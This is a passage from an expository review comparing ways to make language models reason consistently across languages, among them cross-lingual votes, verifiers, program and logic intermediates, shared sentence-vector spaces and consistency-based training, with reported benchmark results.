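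The last column weights each voter by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter is right. These are the best possible weights for independent voters choosing between two answers. A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and the weight climbs steeply as p approaches 1. In the earlier example with one voter at 90% and four at 60%, the strong voter gets 2.2 and the other four get 1.6 combined. The strong voter therefore always decides, and the group is right 90% of the time instead of 79%.

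Weights this steep are risky for the Kimo problem. If the model had made a different mistake in Telugu, the total for 272 would drop to 2.1, and the wrong English answer would win. With accuracy as the weight, 272 would still win comfortably. The formula is meant for choices between two answers, so it undervalues agreement here, where two languages rarely reach the same wrong number by chance. If there were ten equally likely wrong numbers, each vote should gain log 10, or 2.3. The two votes left for 272 without Telugu would then total 6.7, against 4.9 for English.

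Weighting each language's answers by past accuracy also requires questions with known answers in every language. Such questions exist for maths but not for moral advice, so a designer who set the weights anyway would be deciding how much the moral outlook expressed in each language should count.

### Letting the model set the weights

AutoCAP, a system from 2024, needs no past results because it prompts the model to choose the languages and score each one. Each score becomes the weight of that language's vote. The prompts that *AdaMCoT* (2025) used to reproduce AutoCAP also include how much of the model's training text was in each language. For a Llama model, the prompt gives English as 65%. The weights therefore depend on the model's guess about its own abilities, with a strong hint that English is best.

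These weights didn't help when Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a small reasoning model in *Less Languages, Less Tokens*. They used maths problems from PolyMath, which has four levels of difficulty and gives every problem in 18 languages. On the easiest level, Qin and colleagues' equal-weight vote averaged 81.4% and AutoCAP averaged 80.9%. AutoCAP was also slightly behind on the other three levels.

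Both votes were far ahead of ordinary self-consistency in the language of the question, which averaged 66.8% on the easiest level. The averages conceal very different effects on different users:

| Language of the question | Self-consistency in that language | Equal-weight vote across languages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Chinese | 81.6% | 80.0% |
| Spanish | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| Thai | 66.4% | 83.2% |
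| Telugu | 26.4% | 80.8% |
| Swahili | 12.0% | 80.0% |

Under the vote, scores rose 68 points for Swahili speakers and fell seven points for English speakers. Scores across all 18 languages ranged from 77.6% to 84.8%, so they varied far less by language than under self-consistency. At the next difficulty level, the vote again had the higher average, 30.4% against 25.5%, but the English score again fell, from 38.4% to 29.6%.

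The table also supports the English pivot. If a translator could turn the Swahili questions into good English, Swahili speakers might get close to the 88.8% that English speakers get without a vote. The case for voting is strongest when the translator is poor or no language is clearly best, but English was clearly best for this model.

Translation matters for the vote too. A model that scores 12% in Swahili could hardly reach 80% from the Swahili text alone, so the vote probably used the test's ready-made versions in other languages. The MGSM votes by Yu and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues also used ready-made versions, which were human translations. A real user supplies the question in only one language, so the system has to translate it into the others, and one misleading word in the original can cause errors in all the answers. In Qin and colleagues' more realistic set-up, the vote's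 MGSM scores ranged from 52.0% in Telugu to 87.6% in Russian.

### Using other languages to choose among local answers

Voting can add to reasoning in the user's language instead of replacing it. Zhou and colleagues tested a rule in which the model answers eight times each in English, Japanese and Chinese. The rule picks from the answers that appeared in the user's language, but gives more weight to those that also have support in the other two. Suppose eight Japanese attempts at the pencil problem give 36 four times, 31 three times and 41 once. An ordinary vote among them returns 36, but the new rule returns 31 if most of the English and Chinese attempts also gave 31.

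On MGSM, voting raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 77.6% to 86.7% and reduced English's lead over Japanese from 23.6 points to 10.4. Qwen3-8B gained less, rising from 86.7% to 89.5%. It also improved on a set of 483 competition problems, from 47.8% to 66.3% in Japanese and from 75.4% to 77.6% in English. Two reviewers had already removed problems with faulty Japanese translations from this set. Voting corrected 123 wrong answers and changed 14 right answers to wrong ones.

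These results support the idea that models often produce the right answer in a weaker language but the ordinary vote fails to select it. Part of the improvement must come from having more answers, though, since the new rule uses 24 and the ordinary vote uses eight. The rule also can't guarantee that every user gets the same answer, because a Japanese user can't get an answer that never came up in Japanese, however common it was in English.

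### Replacing the vote with a verifier

A vote ignores how good the reasoning is. If bad reasoning in seven languages leads to 36 and good reasoning in one leads to 31, the vote returns 36. *Best-of-L* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count with a verifier, a second model that reads each chain of reasoning and estimates the probability that it is correct. The system returns the answer with the highest estimate, even if only one language produced it.

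To train the verifier, they took English school problems that Google had translated into other languages and had three models solve them in eight languages. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer and kept about 88,000, half of them right and half wrong. The verifier is a small model with 3 billion parameters. They then tested it on six models' answers to the MGSM problems in the same eight languages, taking one answer per language. The last column of the table shows the results when the verifier was given eight English answers instead.

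| Model | One English answer | Vote over eight languages | Verifier over eight languages | Verifier over eight English answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 79.6% | 79.7% | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4% | 73.4% | 84.0% | 90.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 82.0% | 78.1% | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2% | 84.4% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Phi-3 7B | 90.0% | 89.1% | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.4% | 68.8% | 77.2% | 83.2% |

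The plain vote over eight answers failed to beat a single English answer for five of the six models, and for Aya it was ahead by only 0.1 points. The verifier beat the plain vote for every model, by 3.5 to 10.6 points. It usually had a correct answer to pick, since at least one of the eight languages produced one for 89% to 97% of the problems, depending on the model.

For someone who doesn't write in English, the verifier over eight languages was a large improvement. When it chose among eight answers in the user's own language instead, the average over the eight languages was between 70% and 81%, depending on the model. But the verifier did better still with eight English answers, for every model. With only a few answers to choose from, however, a mixture of languages beat the same number of English answers. Rajaee and colleagues suspect that many English answers already cover most of the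 ways of approaching a problem, so other languages add little.

Sets of languages that included English usually did better, but some sets without it beat some sets with it. The researchers left out Swahili, Telugu and Bengali because models do too badly in them to train a useful verifier, so their method remains untested in the languages where Zhang and colleagues found that voting helped most.

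## The case for reasoning in code, logic or a shared meaning space

Pivots, votes and verifiers all rely on reasoning in ordinary language, where the wording of a question can influence every step. With a neutral intermediate, wording matters only when the model converts the question and when it puts the result into the user's language. If a Swahili question and a Thai question become the same program, they get the same result, because the result depends only on the program.

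Suppose a model converts 10% of the Swahili questions and 5% of the Thai ones incorrectly, and that every correct conversion of a question leads to the same result. The Swahili and Thai results can then differ on at most 15% of the questions, because they differ only if at least one conversion is wrong. Chain-of-thought reasoning has no such guarantee, because a model may understand both versions of a question perfectly and still make a mistake partway through one of the chains.

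### Program code

In program-of-thought prompting, the model writes a short program instead of a chain of thought, and an interpreter (software that runs programs) calculates the answer. One example is a question that means "A bus leaves at 8 p.m. and the journey takes three hours. When does it arrive?"

- Swahili: Basi linaondoka saa mbili usiku na safari inachukua saa tatu. Litafika saa ngapi?
- Thai: รถบัสออกสองทุ่ม ใช้เวลาเดินทางสามชั่วโมง จะถึงกี่โมง

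Both versions can become the same three lines of Python:

```
departure = 20
arrival = departure + 3
print(arrival)
```

The program prints 23, which the model reports as "saa tano usiku" in Swahili or "ห้าทุ่ม" in Thai. Both mean 11 p.m.

The conversion can introduce errors. Swahili and Thai speakers count the evening hours from 6 p.m., so both sentences express 8 p.m. with the word for "two". A model that takes the word literally writes `departure = 2`, and the interpreter prints 5 without reporting an error. A model that reasoned entirely in Swahili would avoid the problem, since two plus three is five and "hour five of the night" is the right answer.

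Payoungkhamdee, Tuchinda and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Understanding of Program-of-Thought Reasoning in Cross-Lingual and Multilingual Environments*, measured how well this works on MGSM. They trained four small Llama models on school maths problems, with solutions either in words or in Python, and tested them in ten languages. After training in English only, programs beat words in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and language. They also trained versions on problems in all ten languages. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B, the newest of the four models:

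| Language of the question | Words, trained in English | Programs, trained in English | Words, trained in ten languages | Programs, trained in ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.8% | 68.4% | 66.8% | 76.5% |
| German | 51.2% | 62.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| Russian | 45.2% | 60.4% | 62.4% | 64.0% |
| Japanese | 33.6% | 45.4% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Thai | 39.6% | 43.6% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Swahili | 28.0% | 34.8% | 53.6% | 59.6% |
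| Average of all ten | 44.8% | 53.5% | 57.8% | 62.6% |

Code made the model more accurate but didn't make its accuracy much more even across languages. With English training, English's lead over Russian fell from 17.6 points to 8.0, but its lead over Swahili fell only from 34.8 to 33.6, and its lead over Thai grew slightly. In the three older models, the gap between English and Swahili grew by more than ten points. Training in all ten languages helped Swahili far more than switching to code did.

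The researchers also had a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, rate the programs from 0 (useless) to 4 (fully correct). Programs by Llama 2 7B averaged 2.49 for English questions, 1.87 for German and 0.49 for Bengali. The same problems led to worse programs in German and especially Bengali, so Bengali speakers gained little from the interpreter running code the same way whatever the language of the question.

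These ratings can also guide a vote. Ordinary self-consistency raised Llama 2 7B's average accuracy from 31.6% to 39.2%. Choosing the answer whose programs had the best average rating raised it to 56.6%, and raised the Bengali score from 15.2% to 33.6%. But the rating model has more than fifty times as many parameters as Llama 2 7B, and could probably have solved most of the problems itself. Still, the result suggests that the small model often wrote a correct program whose answer lost the ordinary vote.

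All four models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Current models write much better code, so they should make fewer conversion errors. They also make fewer errors when they reason in words, which leaves less for code to improve.

### Formal logic

With formal logic, the model writes the premises and the question as formulas, and a program called a solver works out whether the conclusion follows. Suppose that Wren is a tumpus, every tumpus is a wumpus, and no wumpus is metallic. (Tests often use invented words so that models can't rely on what they already know.) In a language called Answer Set Programming, or ASP, this becomes:

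```
tumpus(wren).
wumpus(X) :- tumpus(X).
-metallic(X) :- wumpus(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the minus sign means "not". The solver starts from the fact that Wren is a tumpus and derives first that Wren is a wumpus, then that Wren isn't metallic.

Formulas avoid some of the grammar that makes translation awkward. In many languages, the word for "all" changes with the noun that follows it, which complicates generating puzzles from templates. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026), a collection of automatically generated puzzles, therefore replaces "All A are B" with ∀x ∈ A: x ∈ B.

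A designer still has to decide which formal language to use. If these languages were just neutral containers for meaning, the decision would hardly affect accuracy. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, tested this with seven models of between 8 and 671 billion parameters. They compared four options: Pyke, which consists of if-then rules; ASP; first-order logic in its usual symbols; and first-order logic in the notation of NLTK, a Python library. On two sets of logic puzzles, the average scores were:

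| Formal language | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pyke | 45.8% |
| ASP | 53.9% |
| First-order logic, NLTK notation | 60.4% |
| First-order logic, usual symbols | 65.3% |

A formula can fail because the solver can't read it or because it means the wrong thing, so accuracy is the share of formulas that run multiplied by the share of those that give the right answer. The two versions of first-order logic use the same solver and can express the same things, so any real difference in their accuracy comes from notation. But the gap between them is five points and each average has a margin of error of nearly three, so it could be chance. The 19-point gap between Pyke and first-order logic is too large to be chance.

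No formal language was best for every model. Llama 8B averaged 7% with ASP and 52% with first-order logic, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with ASP. Beiser and colleagues suspect that models do best in the formal languages that were common in their training data. If so, formal languages can be high-resource or low-resource, much as natural languages can.

The choice of formal language also limits what a model can express. The study used a third set of puzzles, FOLIO, only with first-order logic because Pyke and ASP can't represent much of the reasoning it requires.

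How much logic helps depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini's best score was 84% with chain of thought and 100% with first-order logic. The much larger DeepSeek-V3's best scores were 99.8% and 100%. The comparison is biased toward logic, because the researchers tried eight styles of prompt for each formal language.

Beiser and Penz had made the same argument in an earlier paper with a narrower experiment. Beiser and Penz (2025), in *Making LLMs Reason?*, used only GPT-4o-mini, Pyke and ASP, but they also varied how the formulas in the prompt's example looked. On puzzles about creatures like Wren, the scores were:

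| Form of the example in the prompt | Pyke | ASP |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders such as p1 and p2 instead of names | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| Names from the puzzle | 75.4% | 70.4% |
| Names, with the formulas marked as code | 93.8% | 81.2% |
| Names, code marking and explanatory comments | 91.0% | 95.6% |

The model wrote much more accurate formulas with names like `wumpus` than with placeholders like `p1`, although a solver treats the two alike. Formulas with placeholders were right only about half the time even when they ran, which is no better than guessing. Some of the helpful names were nonsense words, so the benefit probably came from matching the names in the puzzle rather than from English. Thai names might work just as well for a Thai puzzle, but the study used only English ones.

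A text that uses two words for one thing causes a related problem. If one sentence says "student" and the next says "pupil", a model may write two separate symbols, and the solver can't connect them. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, rewrote English logic problems with synonyms, pronouns and different sentence structures, without changing their meaning. GPT-4's average accuracy over six tests fell from 88% to 57%. Most of the extra errors were formulas that ran normally but gave the wrong answer.

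Telling the models to use one symbol per concept, with examples, made no significant difference. Having them keep a table of every expression and its symbol as they went along, and correct earlier formulas when the table changed, worked much better and raised GPT-4's average to 81%. The small Llama 3 8B often failed to follow this procedure and got worse on several tests until the researchers trained it specifically for this.

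These results are only indirect evidence about other languages, because all the problems were in English. The Swahili version of a puzzle can safely produce the symbol `mwanafunzi` where the English version produces `student`, as long as each set of formulas uses its symbols consistently. But a translator may well use two words where the original had one, which would create the kind of text the models failed on.

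### A shared vector space

Code and logic can represent only questions with a fairly strict structure, while a shared vector space is meant to represent any sentence. Ordinary models may not develop such a space during training, so some researchers have built one and trained a model to work in it.

*SONAR* (2023) introduced a system that turns a sentence into a vector and back into text. Its text version covers 200 languages. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, and the system is trained to give translations of the same sentence similar vectors, according to *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024). "The bus is late" should therefore be close to its Thai translation and far from "The bus is full". UL-XCoT, a method of voting across languages, also relies on a language-invariant space.

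Meta's Large Concept Model uses SONAR for reasoning, or at least for composing text. An encoder turns each sentence of the input into a vector, the model predicts the vector of the next sentence, and a decoder turns the prediction into words. *The Future of AI* (2025) points out that the decoder can express one vector in several languages. Summaries in Thai and Swahili could then come from the same predictions and differ only in the decoder's wording.

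Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version and tested it on writing and expanding summaries. They report that it outperformed ordinary models of the same size in many languages it had not been specifically trained on. InfoQ (2025) adds that it beat Llama 3.1 8B on XLSum, a multilingual set of news summaries, and quotes Meta as conceding there is "still a long path" to the performance of the leading models. Summaries are a weak test of reasoning, though, because most of the content is already in the input.

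Later systems have kept the vectors but moved back towards ordinary text prediction. *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict sentence vectors, but scored it on the words that the decoder produced from them. This simplified the system and gave competitive results, although the largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters.

The most ambitious version so far is *Omnilingual SONAR*, a Meta project by Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) that extends the space to 4,200 language varieties. To test whether translations end up close together, they took a sentence in one language and found the closest vector among candidate sentences in another. Across the original 200 languages, the closest vector belonged to the wrong sentence 0.65% of the time. The error rate was 6.4% when the candidates included altered versions of the right sentence.

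In another test, a classifier learned to recognise the topics of French sentences from their vectors. Without further training, it was on average 99.4% as accurate in 199 other languages as in French. This is close to what supporters of a neutral intermediate hope for, although recognising a sentence's topic takes little reasoning.

Janeiro and colleagues also built Spectrum, which reads a document as a series of these vectors and answers questions about it. They trained it on English documents only. On a reading test with passages in 122 language varieties, Spectrum scored 61.9%. Llama 3.2 3B, the model they built it from, scored 53.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.1%. Spectrum uses about as much computation as Llama 3.2 3B but has roughly three times as many parameters, so it is reasonable to compare it with either model.

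In this test, only the passages were in other languages. The questions, answer options and output were in English, so Spectrum is less neutral than the Large Concept Model. A Swahili speaker with a Swahili question would still need a translator.

Similar vectors are also weaker evidence of invariance than identical programs, because two vectors can be close together and still lead a model to different answers. In one experiment, a decoder reconstructed long English documents almost word for word from their vectors, which would hardly be possible if all sentences with the same meaning had the same vector. The vectors therefore seem to retain some of the wording, which could affect the answer.

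### Breaking a promise

Moral questions are harder to put into a neutral form, because the form has to include a moral rule. Suppose Amina has promised to drive her brother to an exam, but that morning a neighbour needs to go to hospital and she can't take both. She asks whether she must keep her promise.

The simplest rule is that people must do what they have promised. If the program also contains a rule that people must help in an emergency, the solver concludes that Amina must drive her brother and must drive her neighbour. A designer could add a rule that nobody can have two incompatible duties, but then the rules contradict each other. In first-order logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a solver could prove that she must keep her promise and also that she needn't.

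The usual way out is to allow for excuses. ASP has two ways of writing this:

```
must(X) :- promised(X), not excused(X).
must(X) :- promised(X), -excused(X).
```

The word `not` means that the solver cannot prove that there is an excuse, while the minus sign means that it can prove that there is none. If the facts don't mention excuses, the first rule requires Amina to keep her promise, but the second doesn't apply until excuses have been ruled out. Beiser and colleagues found that models have trouble telling these two kinds of negation apart, even in puzzles about imaginary creatures.

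The program also has to define what counts as an excuse. One definition would excuse Amina if keeping the promise would do more harm than breaking it. Another would excuse her only if her brother released her. The first makes the duty to keep a promise depend on the consequences, while the second treats a promise as belonging to the person who received it. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, and a solver can't settle the question because it only applies the definition it gets.

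Even the name `promised` involves a choice, because the Thai word สัญญา (*sanya*) can mean a promise or a contract. If the program had separate rules for promises and contracts, a Thai question might come under either, depending on how the model read the word.

A designer could write the moral rules once and apply them to every question. The answers would then be as uniform as the conversions allowed, but they would follow the designer's view of promises, just as a pivot follows the model's view in English. If the model wrote new rules for each question, the user's language could influence them. Farid and colleagues found that fairness features more strongly in models' English moral reasoning, which suggests that this could easily happen.

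None of the studies of code, logic and vectors above tested this. They used maths problems, logic puzzles, summaries, reading comprehension and topic classification, but no moral questions. Still, the approach makes moral assumptions visible. Amina, or someone who speaks her language, could look at the definition of an excuse and reject it. With a chain of thought, the same assumption might never appear in writing.

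### Objections and replies

Critics can argue that a neutral intermediate only moves the language gap to the conversion step, and the Bengali and Swahili results support this, at least for small models. Supporters can reply that conversion should be easier to improve than reasoning because it is a narrower task. Training on questions in all ten languages raised Llama 3 8B's Swahili score when writing programs from 34.8% to 59.6%. But similar training raised its score when reasoning in words by about as much, so the improvement isn't specific to code.

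Another complaint is that code isn't neutral, because its keywords and most of its variable names are English. The interpreter would still print 23 if `departure` were called `kuondoka`, but the ordinary language in a program may affect whether the model writes it correctly. When Payoungkhamdee and colleagues trained four models on problems in ten languages, the models did best if the comments in the code were in the language of the question, worse with no comments, and worst with English ones. For Llama 3 8B, the averages were 62.6%, 56.5% and 31.6%. The last figure is suspiciously low, since the score on English questions also collapsed, but the order was the same for all four models.

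Shared vector spaces, by contrast, suffer from unbalanced training data. Janeiro and colleagues started from a Llama model that officially supports eight languages, and much of the later training used pairs of sentences in which one was English. Languages with little data benefit mainly from training on related languages. In one experiment, training on better-resourced languages cut the matching error in languages left out of training by up to 20 points, largely because the training set included related languages. When it contained only unrelated families, the error fell by 2 to 5 points.

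But unequal data need not lead to very unequal results. Extending the shared meaning space from 200 languages to 4,200 varieties reduced the matching error on Bible verses in 1,560 languages from 59.4% to 3.9%, without worsening results for the original 200. At least on this measure, a space that began with English at its centre now works well for many other languages.

Some questions can't be put into a language-neutral form, such as a program or a vector that keeps only meaning, because they are about the words themselves. The annotators for *MultiNRC* (2025), a set of reasoning questions written by native speakers, translated its maths and cultural questions into English but couldn't reliably translate its riddles, wordplay and questions about language.

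## The case for using agreement and disagreement to correct the model

Pivots, votes and neutral intermediates change how a model reaches an answer without changing the model itself. Comparing its answers across languages can also reveal its errors. If it answers the same factual question differently in Swahili and Spanish, at least one answer is wrong, and a developer can know this without knowing the right one. Researchers have used such comparisons to retrain models, to make them reconsider a question, and to stop them from answering. One advantage of retraining is that a Swahili speaker can then ask a question in Swahili and get one answer, reasoned in Swahili, with no translation or vote.

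A model can make the same mistake in several languages, so agreement between them doesn't show that an answer is right. The more often this happens, the less a developer can trust the method.

### Rewarding answers that languages share

Elhady and colleagues turned cross-lingual self-consistency into a training signal. They started with 1,000 school maths problems in English, without the answers. The model translated each problem into the other languages itself and then answered every version 32 times. A program extracted the final number from each reply and gave the reply a reward:

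reward for answer y = log q(y)

Here q(y), the target distribution, is the share of samples in a chosen set whose answer is y. An answer given by every sample in the set gets a reward of log 1, or zero, and rarer answers get more negative rewards. A training algorithm (GRPO) then makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the average for that prompt, and less likely if it is below.

The researchers tried three targets: the samples in the same language as the reply, the samples in English, and the samples in all languages combined. One of the MGSM problems shows the difference. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she earns $18. A model that misread "four" as "three" would answer $20. Suppose it answers four times in each of three languages. In English it gives 18 three times and 20 once, in Swahili it gives 18 once and 20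 three times, and in Spanish it always gives 18. The combined target then puts 18 at (0.75 + 0.25 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. The Swahili replies would get these rewards:

| Target | Share for 18 | Share for 20 | Reward for 18 | Reward for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili only | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| English | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.29 | −1.39 |
| All three languages | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.41 | −1.10 |

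Using the model's own Swahili answers as the target would make it more confident in the wrong answer, 20. The English and combined targets both push it towards 18, the English target more strongly. But if the English and Swahili answers were swapped, the English target would favor 20, while the combined target would stay the same.

With any of these targets, the model gets the highest reward by always giving the most frequent answer rather than reproducing the target's mix of answers. Training on the combined target therefore teaches the model to give the answer that would win a vote across languages.

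The reward doesn't depend on whether answers are correct, so a model that answered 0 to every problem in every language would earn the maximum. Elhady and colleagues added a small penalty for drifting from the original model, and they kept the sampling fairly predictable because more randomness sometimes made training unstable.

### What the training achieved

The model didn't collapse into a single answer. Its accuracy on MGSM rose by 7.8, 15.1 and 21.7 points on average for versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. These are some of the scores before and after training, with one answer per question, reasoned in the user's language:

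| Language of the question | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.4% → 50.3% | 78.6% → 81.8% | 84.2% → 88.4% |
| German | 41.2% → 53.6% | 60.4% → 75.2% | 61.6% → 89.2% |
| Russian | 46.5% → 55.2% | 37.4% → 76.0% | 44.0% → 88.4% |
| Thai | 34.6% → 48.0% | 54.8% → 73.2% | 66.0% → 81.6% |
| Bengali | 12.0% → 21.2% | 30.0% → 54.8% | 37.6% → 65.6% |
| Telugu | 4.4% → 7.2% | 18.2% → 24.0% | 21.8% → 44.6% |
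| Swahili | 2.8% → 5.2% | 19.8% → 17.6% | 40.4% → 49.6% |
| Average of all eleven | 33.1% → 40.9% | 44.2% → 59.3% | 55.2% → 76.9% |

The English score fell for the smallest model, and the Swahili score fell for the middle one, each by only about five questions out of 250. The Swahili drop may come from bad translations. If the model changes a problem while translating it, the reward pushes it towards an answer that doesn't follow from the Swahili text. When the model was trained on human translations instead, its Swahili score rose slightly, to 21.2%. Human translations also raised the average by two or three points for the two smaller models, but they didn't help the largest.

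Before training, the smallest model scored higher in Russian than either of the larger ones. Ability doesn't easily explain this, but the larger models may have lost marks for how they wrote their answers. An answer that the program can't read is unlikely to match the others, so the training would also teach a model to write its answers legibly. Some of the biggest gains may come from this. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on Bengali alone raised its scores in the other languages by 15.6 points on average. A formatting habit would carry over easily between languages, though better reasoning might too.

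Elhady and colleagues also measured what the untrained models could do with 32 answers per question and a majority vote:

| Method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 32 answers in the user's language | 37.7% | 50.8% | 61.3% |
| Untrained, 32 answers after self-translation into English | 37.1% | 57.7% | 65.0% |
| Untrained, 32 answers with English reasoning | 38.1% | 57.1% | 70.2% |
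| Trained, one answer in the user's language | 40.9% | 59.3% | 76.9% |

A single answer from the trained model beat all three votes, but for the two smaller models it led the better of the two English methods by less than three points.

The largest model scored 75.6% when trained on long examples of English reasoning, only 1.3 points behind consistency training. The English-trained model quotes the user's question, reasons about it in English and then replies in the user's language, and its replies are about twice as long. Consistency training is a good choice for someone who wants to follow the reasoning in Spanish, but has little advantage if only the final number matters.

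The benefit was smaller on other subjects. On graduate-level science questions, training raised the largest model's average from 28.2% to 32.9%, but telling the untrained model to reason in English raised it to 32.2%.

The training also doesn't guarantee that a model will perform equally well in every language. English's lead over the weakest language shrank from 62 to 44 points for the largest model but grew from 60 to 64 points for the mid-sized one.

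### English or all languages as the target

The choice of target decides whether the other languages learn from English or all of them learn from one another. Elhady and colleagues compared the options directly on their two smaller models:

| Target | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| The language of the reply | 38.7% | 48.8% |
| English | 40.4% | 61.0% |
| All languages combined | 40.9% | 59.6% |

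The last figure should probably be 59.3%, which is the average in the paper's main results and matches the average of the scores for individual languages.

Most of the smallest model's gain didn't require comparing languages, but comparing them accounted for more than two thirds of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain. For the larger model, English was a slightly better target than the combined one. Elhady and colleagues suggest that the English answers contained less noise, since this model began at least 18 points ahead in English. They still prefer the combined target because it should also work in subjects where English isn't dominant. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the two targets in such a subject.

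Differences of one or two points are too small to be conclusive. The first two targets are identical for replies in English, yet the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.0% in English after training with one and 80.8% after training with the other. Evidently, either the training in other languages or chance can change a score by nearly 15 points.

The combined target could also be worse for English speakers. The smallest model's English score rose to 57.8% when English was the target, but fell to 50.3% when its English answers had to agree with its answers in languages where it was mostly wrong.

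### Training on preferred answers

Preference training does something similar with pairs of replies. For each pair, the trainer adjusts the model to make the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely. *CALM* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) chooses the preferred replies by majority vote. A model answers each multiple-choice question several times in each language, and chains of reasoning that reach the most common answer are preferred. The researchers translate each preferred chain into the language of a rejected one, then pair the two. This gives the model an example of the reasoning it should have produced, rather than only a score.

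On a six-language commonsense test, this method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 52.1% to 57.6% in Chinese, from 49.2% to 53.6% in Japanese and from 73.1% to 74.1% in English. The paper's measure of consistency rose from 57.7% to 61.1%. On medical exam questions, average accuracy rose from 58.2% to 61.5%.

Many of the preferred answers were wrong, since the majority answer was only a little more accurate than answers in the best single language. These errors seem to have done little harm. When Wang and colleagues used the official answers to remove the pairs in which the majority was wrong, the trained models generally did no better, perhaps partly because they had fewer pairs to train on.

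Wang and colleagues reject English as the sole target because a model's answers in other languages often contain knowledge that its English answers lack. They limit the method to questions whose answers shouldn't depend on culture.

In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) go beyond that limit with questions about everyday culture that have no single right answer, but they tell the model who is asking. A model told that its user is British may still answer a question about literature with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. The preferred answer is the one the model gives most often across eight languages, provided that it gives it in at least two and there is no tie.

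On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, training raised agreement from 0.41 to 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Gemma 2 27B. But Llama got worse at fitting its answers to the user's stated nationality (from 49.9% to 43.1%) and at questions about the cultures in its training data (from 69.8% to 62.0%). A softer version of the consensus rule recovered most of these losses, and the other two models lost much less.

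A model can be consistent across languages and still ignore the user's background, for example by giving a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language. The consensus leaned towards the United States, whose share of the preferred answers was up to 4.1 points higher than its share of the untrained model's answers. The trained models didn't pick up this tendency, but Resck and colleagues warn that such training could still suppress legitimate cultural differences, and advise using it only when the user's background is explicit.

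The warning applies even more to moral verdicts, because no answer key could show whether the training had improved them. If a model condemned the wealthy parents in the paternity-test dilemma in five languages and supported them in three, this training would teach it to condemn them in all eight.

### Training a model to choose its language

A model could also learn which language to reason in. In *ExpLang*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) first taught Qwen3-4B to name a language before reasoning in it, using about 7,300 examples in 13 languages. They then trained it on maths problems with known answers. For the first quarter of this training, they gave the model a bonus for using little-used languages. After that, they gave it a bonus for using languages that had produced a correct answer to the problem.

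The results were slightly better than those of two versions trained only in English:

| Test | ExpLang | English only | English only, with extra English examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.5% | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 31.9% | 30.8% | 26.4% |
| OlymMATH (easier set) | 24.2% | 23.4% | 23.2% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the lead there equals about a third of a problem. The researchers also cut off the reasoning after 4,096 tokens (pieces of text). This favors models that reason briefly, and ExpLang's reasoning was the shortest of the three.

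The model reasoned entirely in English at first, spread its reasoning over many languages while the first bonus lasted, and had mostly returned to English by the end. This suggests that the other languages were useful mainly as practice. Gao and colleagues argue that what the model learned in them carried over to its reasoning in English. Before training, it did better in another language than in English in 22% of comparisons, and that share fell afterwards. It also fell in the English-only version, though by less. For users, the clearest benefit may be that ExpLang more reliably reasons in the language they request. When told to use one of the 12 other languages, it did so more than 99% of the time, compared with 64% to 82% for the English-only versions.

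### Disagreement as a reason to reconsider

Developers can use disagreement without retraining the model. In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) show the model the reasons behind each answer, which a vote ignores, and ask it to reconsider. Their system, SEMJ, judges whether a proposed answer to a question is correct.

Take a sentence about a bag that tore when a boy put a toy in it "because it was too flimsy", with "the toy" as the proposed answer to what was flimsy. SEMJ works as follows:

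1. The judge translates the sentence and the answer into other languages, giving four versions.
2. It judges each version separately and writes down its reasons.
3. A program calculates the share of pairs of versions that got the same verdict.
4. If the share is below 0.8, the judge gets all the verdicts and reasons and judges again, for up to three rounds.

When four yes-or-no verdicts split three to one, three of the six pairs agree, for an agreement rate of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, the judge therefore has to try again unless all four verdicts match.

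Different languages can provide different evidence. In German, the word for "it" shows whether the bag or the toy was flimsy, because the two nouns have different genders. But the judge translates the sentence itself, so it has to resolve what was flimsy before it can choose the German word.

Fu and Lu tested SEMJ with Qwen2.5-7B. Half of the proposed answers were correct, so guessing would score about 50%.

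| Test | One verdict | Vote across languages | Second look in one language | SEMJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 58.6% | 49.0% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Wino-X | 67.0% | 50.4% | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| XStoryCloze | 74.5% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| Belebele | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| MMLU-ProX | 56.2% | 57.1% | 58.5% | 60.3% |

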